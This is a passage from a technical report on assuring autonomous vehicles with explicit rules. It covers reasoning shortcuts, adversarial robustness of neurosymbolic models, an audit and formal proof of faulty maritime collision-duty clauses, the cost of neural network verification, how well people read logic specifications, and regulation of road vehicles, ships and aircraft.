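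Restricting each detector's input reduces the number of shortcuts. Suppose one detector receives only the part of the image with the traffic light, and another only the road ahead. If the training data include every combination, the number of shortcuts falls to zero by the same calculation. But if pedestrians appear only at red lights, a pedestrian detector that never reports anything also fits the data, and a car using it would not stop for a pedestrian at a green light.

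### Finding and preventing shortcuts

A task may allow many shortcuts that training never produces. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits, giving them only the results. All 94 shortcuts appeared in products equal to zero, where one digit can be anything as long as the other is zero. When Xu changed the task so that 7 played the role of zero, every shortcut moved to 7. No shortcuts appeared for twelve other results that were also ambiguous in theory. Ordinary misreadings would have produced about two-thirds as many of these errors, so training accounts for only part of them.

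In the car's rule, a red light plays the same role as zero, because the car must stop with or without a pedestrian. Xu's results suggest looking first at scenes where one condition determines the action by itself. But those results come from digits, and driving tasks are more ambiguous. BDD-OIA, a dashcam dataset, has 20 independent yes-or-no predicates and four yes-or-no action labels, so more than a million combinations of predicates lead to at most 16 combinations of actions.

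Software can check a rule set for shortcuts before training. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool that estimates how many there are, and the constraint solver in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* checks whether any exist. Checking only that no two symbols can swap meanings can miss shortcuts. The same paper gives an example in which every such swap breaks a rule, but rotating meanings among a larger group of symbols satisfies all the rules.

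The tools can also give wrong results. The same work analyses which alternative mappings are relabellings of one another, and its definition assumes that all symbols share one set of values. Xu applied this definition to a task with colours, shapes, materials and sizes by padding each set to the same length. The analysis then classified 90.91% of pairs of mappings as unrelated, when the correct figure was zero. The result also depended on the order in which a file listed the attributes.

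The most direct remedy is to label the predicates. In results collected by Marconato and colleagues, this prevented all shortcuts on tasks with digits and simple objects, but not on BDD-OIA. Three other methods also left some shortcuts there, including one that ties each predicate to a few labelled examples. The remaining methods had not been tested on BDD-OIA. An engineer can also add a rule, such as one that forbids a light from being both red and green. If the training data include pedestrians at green lights, a network that reports pedestrians as red lights would then break this rule in those scenes.

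*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) encodes the rules and constraints in a single matrix and finds that how a system connects its network to its logic matters a great deal.

If a shortcut can't be ruled out, the network should at least be uncertain about the affected predicates. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) explains that a network predicting each predicate independently settles on one of the possible meanings without evidence for it. One remedy is to train several networks and encourage them to differ. If they agree on the action but disagree on whether there is a pedestrian, an action filter can assume there is one.

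### The Scallop study

A network that gets its predicates right on ordinary images may still get them wrong on altered ones. Richards, Yaros and colleagues at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested this in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025). They used Scallop, a logic programming language that passes training signals from a rule's result back to the network that supplies the rule's predicates. To save time, Scallop considers only the k most likely ways of reaching each result.

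For each task, they compared a Scallop model with a purely neural one built on the same kind of image or sound network. The tasks included adding handwritten digits, counting how many images showed a 3 or a 4, classifying photographs using 11 concepts such as "has wheels", and identifying leaves by shape, edge and texture. The Pathfinder task was to decide whether a line connected two dots, and the speech task was to recognise single words from their sounds.

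The attacker knew the whole model, including its rules, and computed small input changes that would cause errors. Separate tests used ordinary corruptions such as fog, blur and rotation. The table gives results for k = 3, with the neural model first in each pair. "Lost" means the share of the original accuracy that disappeared.

| Task | Accuracy | Lost under attack | Lost under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
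| Adding 2 digits | 98.4%, 98.6% | 8.0%, 4.5% | 37.8%, 20.0% |
| Adding 5 digits | 28.3%, 96.3% | 99.1%, 10.4% | 58.4%, 47.9% |
| Counting 3s and 4s in 5 images | 97.5%, 98.1% | 31.4%, 9.0% | 27.8%, 14.5% |
| Photographs | 77.2%, 71.3% | 97.2%, 94.3% | 19.6%, 18.7% |
| Leaves | 86.3%, 81.8% | 60.0%, 70.5% | 30.2%, 29.7% |
| Pathfinder | 72.6%, 73.4% | 71.3%, 99.0% | Not reported |
| Speech | 86.2%, 84.8% | 66.4%, 86.9% | Not reported |

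The Scallop models were clearly more robust at adding and counting. Counting gives the fairest comparison because both models were about equally accurate before the attack, whereas the neural model had barely learned the five-digit sum. On photographs, the attack left both models with less than 5% accuracy. On leaves, Pathfinder and speech, the Scallop models lost more accuracy than the neural models.

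One explanation is that a written rule removes the need to learn a calculation but doesn't protect the detectors. To add or count, the neural model had to learn a calculation, which the attacker could exploit. Recognising a leaf's edge or a speech sound depends mainly on perception. Most driving rules involve both calculation and perception, so an engineer can't assume that adding a rule will make a vehicle harder to attack.

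The Scallop model also learned a reasoning shortcut on Pathfinder. It was supposed to mark the dots and the connections between neighbouring pixels, then trace the path. When the researchers plotted these predicates, they found that the model used the same small circuit in every image and switched a single dot on or off to give its answer. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this. Richards and colleagues link the shortcut to the model's weakness under attack. This is plausible, but the leaf and speech models were also weaker under attack than their neural counterparts, and the study reports no shortcuts in them.

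*Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) proposes using relations between objects to protect perception from attacks. The system detects objects and builds a scene graph, a network of statements such as "the car is on the road". If an attacker adds a false car that has no plausible relation to the road, the graph could expose it. The paper demonstrates the design in simulators and on real data. An engineer would also want to test it, as in the Scallop study, against an attacker who knows about the graph and could try to falsify the relations as well as the object.

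### Learning where a vision model fails

A rule learner can help find the conditions in which a detector is unreliable. In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera used ILP to describe groups of images on which a vision model often fails. They first created known weaknesses, for example by training a model on vehicle images with very few utility bikes, which look much like mountain bikes.

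A program then described each test image in predicates. Images that the model got wrong became positive examples, and those it got right became negative ones. Three ILP systems, including Popper, searched for rules that separated the two groups. A rule for the bikes might look like this:

```
misclassified(Image) :- contains(Image,Vehicle), shape(Vehicle,utility_bike).
```

The rules correctly described the planted weaknesses, both in computer-generated images and in photographs from ImageNet. Collevati and colleagues then trained the model on more images that fitted the rules, and its errors fell considerably. The result is encouraging, but a planted weakness with a simple description is easier to find than an unknown one. The vocabulary also limits what the learner can find, since no rule can link errors to fog or low sun if no predicate describes them.

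Such a rule is useful for choosing tests and collecting training data, but it may not work as a warning in the vehicle. To apply the rule above, the vehicle would have to recognise a utility bike, which its detector fails to do. A learned rule that predicts failure in rain or at a particular junction is more useful on the road, because the vehicle can check those conditions with a rain sensor or a map.

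### A test plan for both kinds of rule

An engineer can run every test twice, once with predicates labelled by people and once with those the system produces. If the rule fails with the human labels, the rule or its vocabulary is at fault. If it fails only with the system's predicates, the fault is in grounding, the step that derives predicates from sensor data. For instance, if a rule set catches 39 of 44 incursions with human labels and 33 with the system's, better detectors could recover six of the 11 missed incursions, but the other five would require changes to the rules or their vocabulary.

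| Test | What the engineer changes | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| New locations | Airport, port or city | Recall or precision drops |
| Rare events | Events absent from the examples and the design documents | No rule applies |
| Altered sensor input | Fog, blur, delay, deliberate attack | Misses increase in one condition |
| Missing predicates | One predicate at a time | The rule falls silent |
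| Changed law | One clause or limit | Actions stay the same, or change where they shouldn't |

To test performance in new locations, the engineer should keep whole sites out of training and rule design, because randomly chosen test recordings would include roads the system was trained on. *Driving on Memory* (2026) investigates how far remembered information about static surroundings can raise benchmark scores without a view of current traffic. An engineer can run a similar test by hiding other vehicles from the planner. If the planner's score hardly changes, the benchmark is a poor measure of how it handles traffic.

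Testing recall on rare events takes more cases than most tests contain. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, an engineer needs 59 independent hazards with no misses. To show that it is at least 99%, the engineer needs 299. Few operators have that many real incidents, so most cases will have to come from simulation. The engineer should also set aside some incident reports for testing before anyone writes or learns a rule from them.

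To test the rules on altered input, the engineer can flip predicates at random, as Chen and colleagues did, and see which ones matter most. Random flips don't reproduce the correlated errors that fog or an attack would cause, so the plan also needs altered images and radar tracks. An action filter should be tested in closed-loop simulation, because each action it blocks changes what the sensors detect next. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds a symbolic guard to a finished driving model and tests the two together in closed-loop simulation under distribution shift.

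Removing predicates tests the closed-world assumption, which treats missing facts as false, so a failed feed for `cross_runway` looks like a clear runway. The system should distinguish "false" from "unknown" and have a safe response to "unknown". Removing the cut-in predicate from the following-distance rule has a milder effect, because the rule loses an exception and raises more alarms.

A change in the law tests both the rule and whether its predicates mean what they should. With a hand-written rule, the engineer edits the clause and checks that only the intended actions change. With an induced rule, someone also has to relabel the examples that the new law affects and run the learner again. The ambulance example shows why the test should include laws that distinguish between predicates the old law treated alike, since a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights will fail as soon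 as the law treats them differently.

### Failures typical of each source

Hand-written rules tend to fail in situations their authors did not foresee or where a modelling assumption is wrong. For example, the ship filter assumes there is only one other vessel, and *RuleFuser* assumes that other cars hold their speed. Such failures are sudden, since a rule may work perfectly until a third ship appears. Reviewers can often anticipate them if the authors list their assumptions, and the tests in new locations should deliberately violate each assumption.

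Induced rules tend to fail where their examples have gaps or are biased. The overtaking rule missed part of the legal arc because it had no positive example there, and *FLoRA* learned to allow speeding because drivers often speed while overtaking. More varied examples can close a gap, as the gain from adding reports to the runway system suggests, but they can't correct a bias that all the examples share. The engineer should therefore compare the examples with the places and events in the test plan before running the learner, and check the resulting rules against the law.

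Hand-written and learned rules can fail together because both depend on a vocabulary that people chose. For example, the runway predicates cannot express a rule against lining up to land on a taxiway, whether an expert writes the rules or an algorithm learns them.

Few studies directly compare hand-written rules with learned rules under sensor error or in new conditions. The runway test used hand-written predicates, and the planner in *FLoRA* received the recorded future movements of other vehicles. Chen and colleagues and the Scallop study compared hand-written rules with neural networks that contain no explicit rules.

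A fair comparison would give an expert and a rule learner the same predicates and reports, and show neither the test sites. It would then run both rule sets at those sites with human labels, with the system's own predicates, and with increasing sensor error. Errors in grounding the predicates would affect both sets, but not necessarily equally. A set with longer clauses would miss more hazards as detection got worse, while one with more exceptions would be more sensitive to false detections.

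## Reading, proving and editing the rules

An assurance engineer can audit a set of rules by reading them, running them on particular cases, proving properties that must hold in every case, and changing them and checking again. Running cases works for any model, but the other three tasks need a model that a person can read and a program can analyze. This is the main argument for explicit rules, including those learned from data.

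The hand-written duty clauses in the marine study are a good example to audit because they are short and the right answers are set by law. Treloar and colleagues printed them as background knowledge for their learning experiments and describe the work as preliminary. The audit below checks the printed clauses, which may differ from the code they ran.

### Reading the duty clauses

The clauses classify an encounter between two ships and assign duties. Here they are with shorter names and reordered conditions:

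```
1  overtaking(A,B) :- sector(B,A,S), S>=10, S=<22, risk(B,A).
2  head_on(A,B)    :- sector(A,B,0), sector(B,A,0), risk(A,B).
3  crossing(A,B)   :- not(head_on(A,B)), not(overtaking(A,B)), risk(A,B).
4  give_way(A,B)   :- aft(A,B), overtaking(A,B).
5  give_way(A,B)   :- rule14_crossing(A,B).
6  give_way(A,B)   :- starboard(A,B), crossing(A,B).
7  stand_on(A,B)   :- aft(B,A), overtaking(A,B).
8  stand_on(A,B)   :- port(A,B), crossing(A,B).
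```

As in the learning experiments, `sector(A,B,S)` means that B lies in sector S as seen from A. The zone predicates use the same argument order, so `aft(A,B)` means that B is behind A's beam. `starboard` covers sectors 1 to 15 and `port` covers 17 to 31.

A reader can find one fault without running the rules. Line 5 depends on `rule14_crossing`, which no clause defines. Rule 14 is the head-on rule, so the name should presumably be `head_on`. As printed, two ships that meet head-on have no duty, because line 3 excludes them from the crossing rule, but the law requires both to turn to starboard.

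The software would probably not report this mistake. In the original notation, every rule name is an argument of one general predicate, `applies`. Prolog normally raises an error when a program calls a predicate that doesn't exist, but an unknown argument produces no answer. A short script could find the mistake by listing every name that is used in a condition but never in a conclusion.

Lines 4 and 7 are harder to judge by eye. `aft(A,B)` is defined to mean that B is aft of A, but someone who reads it in English word order, as "A is aft of B", will find both lines plausible. Under that reading, line 4 makes the ship behind give way.

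### Running one encounter

Suppose two ships are on the same heading, and the automated ship bears 120 degrees from the other. Under Rule 13, a ship closing from that bearing is overtaking and must keep clear. From the automated ship, the other ship bears 300 degrees.

Exactly parallel courses never meet, so let the automated ship head 5 degrees further left. At 10 m/s, it is then on a collision course with the other ship if that ship is travelling at about 9.5 m/s. The other ship's bearing changes to 305 degrees, but both bearings lie in sector 27. The automated ship is in the other's sector 11. For the automated ship, the clauses work out as follows:

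1. Sector 11 lies between 10 and 22, so the automated ship is overtaking.
2. Line 4 would make it give way if the other ship were behind its beam. The other ship is in sector 27, ahead of the beam, so the clause fails.
3. Line 5 has no definition behind it, and line 6 fails because the encounter is not a crossing.
4. Line 7 makes it stand on if it is behind the other ship's beam. Sector 11 is behind the beam, so the clause succeeds.

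The automated ship therefore has to stand on, holding its course and speed, when the law requires it to keep clear. This is probably because someone swapped the arguments of `aft` in lines 4 and 7.

The clauses give the opposite error for the other ship. It is not overtaking anyone, so line 3 treats the encounter as a crossing. The automated ship is on its starboard side, so line 6 makes the other ship give way. If both ships ran these clauses, one would still avoid the other, and a simulation might show no collision. But a human crew would follow the law and hold their course, so neither ship would give way.

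With the learned overtaking rule, which misses sector 11, the automated ship also stands on, but because of the crossing rule and line 8. The hand-written and learned versions give the same wrong answer for different reasons, so comparing only their outputs would show no disagreement.

Running the case also shows that line 1 needs `risk(other,own)`, but the training examples state the risk only as `risk(own,other)`. With facts in that form, the hand-written overtaking rule never applies to the automated ship. The trace above assumes that someone has entered the risk in both directions.

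### Proving a property by resolution

To find out whether the fault seen in the encounter at 120 degrees affects every overtaking ship, an engineer can use resolution, a method of proof that combines clauses. If one clause is "P or Q" and another is "not P or R", at least one of Q and R must be true, so a program can add the clause "Q or R". To prove a claim, the program assumes that the claim is false and combines clauses until it reaches a contradiction.

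An if-then clause has to become an "or" statement first. "Stand on if overtaking and aft" becomes "stand on, or not overtaking, or not aft". The proof needs two clauses:

```
stand_on(A,B)  or  not overtaking(A,B)  or  not aft(B,A)
aft(B,A)       or  not overtaking(A,B)
```

The first is line 7. The second holds because the overtaking arc (sectors 10 to 22) lies inside the aft zone (sectors 9 to 23). The claim is that every overtaking ship stands on. If that were false, there would be two ships, `own` and `other`, for which `overtaking(own,other)` is true and `stand_on(own,other)` is false.

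1. Combining "not `stand_on(own,other)`" with the first clause gives "not `overtaking(own,other)`, or not `aft(other,own)`".
2. Combining this with the second clause gives "not `overtaking(own,other)`".
3. This contradicts the assumption that `own` is overtaking `other`.

The claim is therefore true, and the clauses as printed give every overtaking ship the wrong duty. Test runs could not establish this as firmly, however many were done.

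Checking a logic program, like checking a neural network, can take very long in the worst case. But rules such as these are few and refer to a limited set of objects. Programs in Datalog, a simple logic language, can derive only finitely many facts, so the search always ends. The marine clauses also compare numbers, which basic Datalog can't do. *A Datalog Hammer for Supervisor Verification Conditions Modulo Simple Linear Arithmetic* (2021) presents a method that handles rules with simple arithmetic and automatically proves safety conditions and invariants (properties that must always hold). Its example is a supervisor, a small rule-based program that compares updated control software with a certified version.

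Under the closed-world assumption, a missing fact can make `not(overtaking(A,B))` in line 3 true, so a proof about the crossing rule assumes that the program has all the relevant facts.

### The cost of verifying a neural network

Verifying a neural network usually means checking whether its output stays within limits for every input in a given range, for instance whether a classifier gives the same label to every image close to a given one. Many networks are built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit has two cases, so 50 units can have up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of cases.

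Verification tools avoid trying them all by calculating upper and lower bounds on what each unit can output and checking whether the bounds settle the question. If not, they split the problem, for example by treating the two cases of one unit separately, and calculate tighter bounds for each part. α,β-CROWN, which works this way, won the 2026 edition of an annual competition for such tools. Eleven teams submitted 13 tools that year, ten of which ran on machines with a graphics processor (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eight teams took part the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

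The competition's rules show roughly how much computing time verification takes. The time limits for one set of questions can total at most six hours, which allows, for example, 100 questions of 3.6 minutes each. A tool that runs out of time on a question scores nothing for it. The field is growing and its tools are now applied to large image networks, but Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

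Rounding can also make it unclear whether a property holds. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could both be marked correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet its limits exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Rules that use whole-number sectors avoid this problem, but rounding can still matter when a program converts a measured bearing into a sector.

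Stating the property is a more basic difficulty. "An overtaking ship gives way" takes one line with the marine predicates. For a network that steers directly from camera images, someone would first have to write a formula that defines which possible images show a ship being overtaken, and nobody knows how to do that. Properties are easier to state for networks whose inputs are already distances and angles.

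A hybrid of a neural detector and explicit rules keeps only part of the rules' advantage. The engineer can prove that the right predicates lead to the right duty, but the proof does not cover grounding errors, in which the detector gets the predicates wrong. If the network and the rules are also trained together, or if the rules are weighted, the engineer can no longer check each clause separately. The arguments for induced rules are therefore strongest where the data are already symbolic, and few vehicles start from such data.

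### Changing a clause and checking again

Swapping the arguments of `aft` in lines 4 and 7 only partly repairs the duty clauses. The automated ship at 120 degrees then gives way, as it should, but the other ship still has to give way too, because line 3 checks only whether a ship is overtaking, not whether it is being overtaken. By law, the overtaken ship must hold its course so that the overtaking ship can predict where it will be.

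A fuller repair replaces lines 3, 4, 5 and 7:

```
crossing(A,B) :- risk(A,B), not(head_on(A,B)),
                 not(overtaking(A,B)), not(overtaking(B,A)).
give_way(A,B) :- overtaking(A,B).
give_way(A,B) :- head_on(A,B).
stand_on(A,B) :- overtaking(B,A).
```

Each ship can see the other in any of 32 sectors, which gives 1,024 combinations, few enough for the engineer to check them all. In 247 of them, the automated ship is in the other ship's overtaking arc, but the other ship is not in the automated ship's arc. In another 247, the roles are reversed. The table counts the automated ship's duties in these cases, assuming a risk of collision and accepting the hand-written limits of the arc.

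| Clauses | Automated ship overtakes (should give way) | Automated ship is overtaken (should stand on) |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | Stands on in 221, has both duties in 26 | Stands on in 114, gives way in 114, has no duty in 19 |
| `aft` arguments swapped | Gives way in 221, has both duties in 26 | Same as above |
| Fuller repair | Gives way in 247 | Stands on in 247 |

The simple swap would have passed a test of the original 120-degree case from the automated ship's side, but it leaves more than half the cases in the last column wrong.

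Even the fuller repair leaves two groups of combinations to examine. In 169, each ship is in the other's overtaking arc, and both duties apply. Ships in these positions move apart if both are going ahead, so the conflict matters only if the software wrongly reports a risk of collision. In another 18, the other ship is in sector 0, almost straight ahead, but the encounter does not count as head-on. Sector 0 belongs to neither `starboard` nor `port`, so the automated ship has no duty.

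Such a case can occur at sea. Suppose the automated ship travels at 10 m/s and a ship 5 degrees to the right of its bow approaches at 5 m/s on a collision course. The automated ship then appears about 10 degrees to the left of the other ship's bow. The law requires the automated ship to act whether this counts as a crossing or a head-on encounter. The cautious fix would be to add sector 0 to `starboard`, and the engineer would then have to run all the combinations again.

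The engineer can edit a learned clause as directly as a hand-written one. Changing 12 to 10 in the learned overtaking rule makes it cover the same sectors as the hand-written rule, with no retraining. To correct a neural network, a developer usually has to train it further and then repeat the tests, because the change may affect other outputs.

The edit lasts only until someone runs the learner again. To preserve it, the engineer can add a positive example in sector 10 or state the requirement as a constraint in the background knowledge. If the learner has to satisfy every constraint, any rule it returns will meet the stated requirement. A learner that tolerates noise may treat the new example as an error, and one with an incomplete search may miss a rule that meets the requirement. Changing a single label can also produce an entirely different rule, so the engineer has to repeat the whole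 audit after each run, not just check the clause that was supposed to change.

An engineer can constrain the search too tightly. If the engineer defines a predicate `overtaking_arc` for sectors 10 to 22 and allows only clauses that use it, the learner will return the right rule, but the engineer has in effect written it by hand, so the result is not independent evidence that the rule is correct. Tight constraints can also exclude a better rule that the engineer did not think of.

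Rules in temporal logic also need to be checked for consistency, because two requirements may each be reasonable but impossible to satisfy together. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficient consistency checking for signal temporal logic (STL) requirements as an important open problem. An engineer who adds a time limit to one STL rule may therefore have no quick way to confirm that the whole set can still be met.

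### Can people follow a learned program?

Running and proving a rule both depend on someone knowing what it should say, and that person usually starts by reading it. Experiments on reading learned programs have been fairly encouraging. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) measured comprehensibility by how accurately people applied a program to new cases after studying it briefly.

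The pilot had 16 computer science students who knew Prolog well. They read short programs defining family relations such as "grandparent" and "ancestor", and 13 of the 16 answered every question correctly. The main trial had 78 cognitive science students with less experience. They did better when the predicates had meaningful names, such as `father`, than when they had labels such as `q1`. Fewer than half the students worked out the meaning of the hardest program, "ancestor", which refers to itself. Those who did scored 5.75 out of 7 on average, against 3.08 for those who gave a wrong meaning.

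The second trial compared learning from examples with reading a learned rule. Another 43 students saw an invented chemistry problem with the same structure as "grandparent" but unfamiliar names. Of the 22 who first tried to find the rule themselves, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7, and 5.24 after they had seen the rules that Metagol, an ILP system, had learned. A separate group of 21, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33.

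These results support the claim that people can use a rule they could not have found. But the students had all studied logic and Prolog, and the second group still got more than a third of the answers wrong on a program of four short clauses. They only had to work out what the program implied, whereas an auditor must also judge whether it is right. Someone could apply line 7 of the duty clauses correctly without noticing that it contradicts the law.

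### Can people tell whether a specification is safe?

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people a task closer to an audit. Participants judged whether an STL formula would guarantee that a robot team won a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The opposing robots never moved. A formula was valid only if every plan that satisfied it led to a win, so participants had to consider all the plans it allowed. Each person judged 30 formulas, answering that each was valid, could not be satisfied by any plan, or allowed a losing plan.

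Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants were indeed biased towards that answer. They were right more often than wrong about valid formulas, but the reverse was true for formulas that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan. In an audit, this habit would lead a reviewer to approve a rule after imagining one encounter in which it works.

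People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and only 13 participants rated themselves as familiar with the subject. These 13 were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Participants saw each rule as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole explanation.

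The study has limits as a guide to professional audits. Participants were new to the task and had no software to help them, and mistakes cost them only a small part of their payment. Siu and colleagues do not apply the figures to real robot validation. However, their formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols, and many vehicle rules are longer. They also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable or transparent, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

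People answer simpler questions about formulas more accurately. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how students and researchers misunderstand linear temporal logic, a relative of STL without measured quantities. Some of their questions asked whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers to those questions and found higher accuracy than in their own study. Participants had more trouble recognising a sequence that broke the formula than one that satisfied it, which resembles the bias in the capture-the-flag task. The comparison is loose, because these participants had training in logic and chose between two answers instead of three.

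Training is one possible remedy. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning, in which people work through problems instead of only reading explanations, but the task remained difficult.

Changing the notation may help more. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) split long formulas into levels and tested them on 25 people with technical education, who understood the hierarchical version faster and more accurately than the flat one. But the study excluded people who did badly on the objective questions, so the result applies only to readers who already understood temporal logic fairly well.

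Tools that generate examples address the problem more directly. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) formalises dangerous traffic situations from an international standard and describes a program called STL Debugger. A user writes a formula, compares behaviour that satisfies it with what they meant, and revises the formula. The researchers found the tool useful even though they had backgrounds in logic.

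Siu and colleagues likewise recommend showing people examples of behaviour along with the specification, and asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. For the duty clauses, an engineer could show reviewers the printed and repaired versions without saying which is which, along with a drawing of the encounter at 120 degrees and the duties each version assigns. The engineer could also plant known faults, such as swapped arguments, in a set of rules and count how many the reviewers find. The safety case can then include a measured recall for the human review, instead of only a statement that experts read the rules.

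## Presenting the rules to a regulator and maintaining them

Regulators of cars, ships and aircraft approve vehicles and systems, not individual rules. As of October 2026, none of the main regulatory texts requires a manufacturer to use explicit rules. A manufacturer presents its rules to the regulator as part of an argument that the vehicle obeys the law and is acceptably safe, so an assurance engineer needs to know what that argument must contain.

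### Road vehicles

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted for a regulation on automated driving systems. It has no legal force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. A parallel global technical regulation is intended for members of a second treaty, including the United States. Both cover vehicles that can perform the whole driving task within defined conditions (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

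Manufacturers must submit a safety case and monitor their vehicles after deployment, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on the draft. They also need an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, UN News (2026) reports. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes performance requirements that include obeying traffic rules in its comments on the draft.

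The UN texts offer few fixed tests of whether a vehicle obeys traffic rules. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail criteria. The general benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, manufacturers should explain how they apply this benchmark, and no approach is presumed better than another. A manufacturer could therefore define careful driving partly through formalised traffic rules.

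Consumer Reports objects that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warns that safety cases could become unreviewed self-attestation in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Explicit rules partly address the lack of objective criteria, because an outsider can run a formula on a vehicle's recordings. They do little to prevent unreviewed self-attestation unless the outsider also receives the recordings and the definitions of the predicates.

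Chinese researchers and officials have gone further towards testing rule by rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* presents a method with 12 core driving tasks and 398 criteria, which testers apply in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. A formalised rule could serve directly as one of those criteria. By contrast, the UN rules for driver-assistance systems (published on EUR-Lex), where a human driver remains in charge, allow for the possibility that full compliance with every country's traffic rules is not achievable.

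Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel "safely and legally", and defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Even the supplier of a hard rule therefore has to estimate how often the vehicle will break it. Suppose a planner proposes an illegal action in 2% of relevant situations, and the filter's detectors miss the fact that makes the action illegal in 0.5%. If the two errors are independent, the vehicle breaks the rule in 0.01% of situations. If fog causes both the planner and the detectors to fail, the rate could reach 0.5%.

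In *Automated vehicles*, the UK Department for Transport (2026) proposed ten safety principles for applying the Act. The first is that vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code. The department left explainability out of the principles because it thinks the subject is better handled elsewhere in the regulations. It also rejected a numerical safety target, since small early deployments would not produce enough data to show whether a fleet had met one.

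The tenth principle matters more for induced rules. It says that where a safety assessment uses data derived from human drivers, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and attentive and who obey traffic rules. *FLoRA* treated all recorded driving as correct, so the rules it learned allow speeding while overtaking. A British applicant using such a method would first have to filter out the offences, which would require formalised traffic rules. The principles are still in draft. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

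### Ships and aircraft

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July and is not mandatory. A mandatory version is due to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. In the meantime, governments will gather experience with the voluntary code.

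The MASS Code is goal-based, so it sets outcomes and leaves the method open. Autonomous ships must be as safe as conventional ships, according to IMO (2026). The code supplements existing conventions (MarineLink, *MSC 111 Expected to Adopt MASS Code*, 2026), so the collision regulations still apply in full. An applicant who relies on Krasowski and Althoff's formulas would need other evidence for shoals, narrow channels and encounters with several vessels.

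Guidance on symbolic rules is easier to find from classification societies, the private bodies that inspect and certify ships. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describe rule-based systems as predictable and straightforward but weak on complex data. Their example is a program that checks a vessel's design against requirements, not one that steers it. They define machine learning as finding patterns without being explicitly programmed with rules. An induced rule fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is an explicit rule that a program learned from data.

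In aviation, that ambiguity could decide which requirements apply. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance in March 2024. The guidance covers Level 1, where software assists people, and Level 2, where people and software work together. EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", a documented process for collecting, preparing and dividing the data and for training and testing the model.

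A formal proposal from EASA followed in November 2025. It responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and covers data-driven systems, including supervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

Inductive logic programming learns from labelled examples, so on a plain reading an induced runway rule falls within this scope, while a hand-written rule in ordinary software does not, even if its text is identical. The data records would still be needed even though an applicant might argue that a clause becomes ordinary software once people have reviewed and frozen it, because that argument addresses how the clause behaves, not whether the examples missed a hazard.

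The level also depends on how a rule is attached to the system. A runway monitor that warns a controller looks like Level 1 assistance. A filter that overrides taxi commands without a person involved probably goes beyond Level 2, and Waller lists such advanced automation among the subjects EASA is exploring between 2024 and 2027.

### Standards, and how the texts compare

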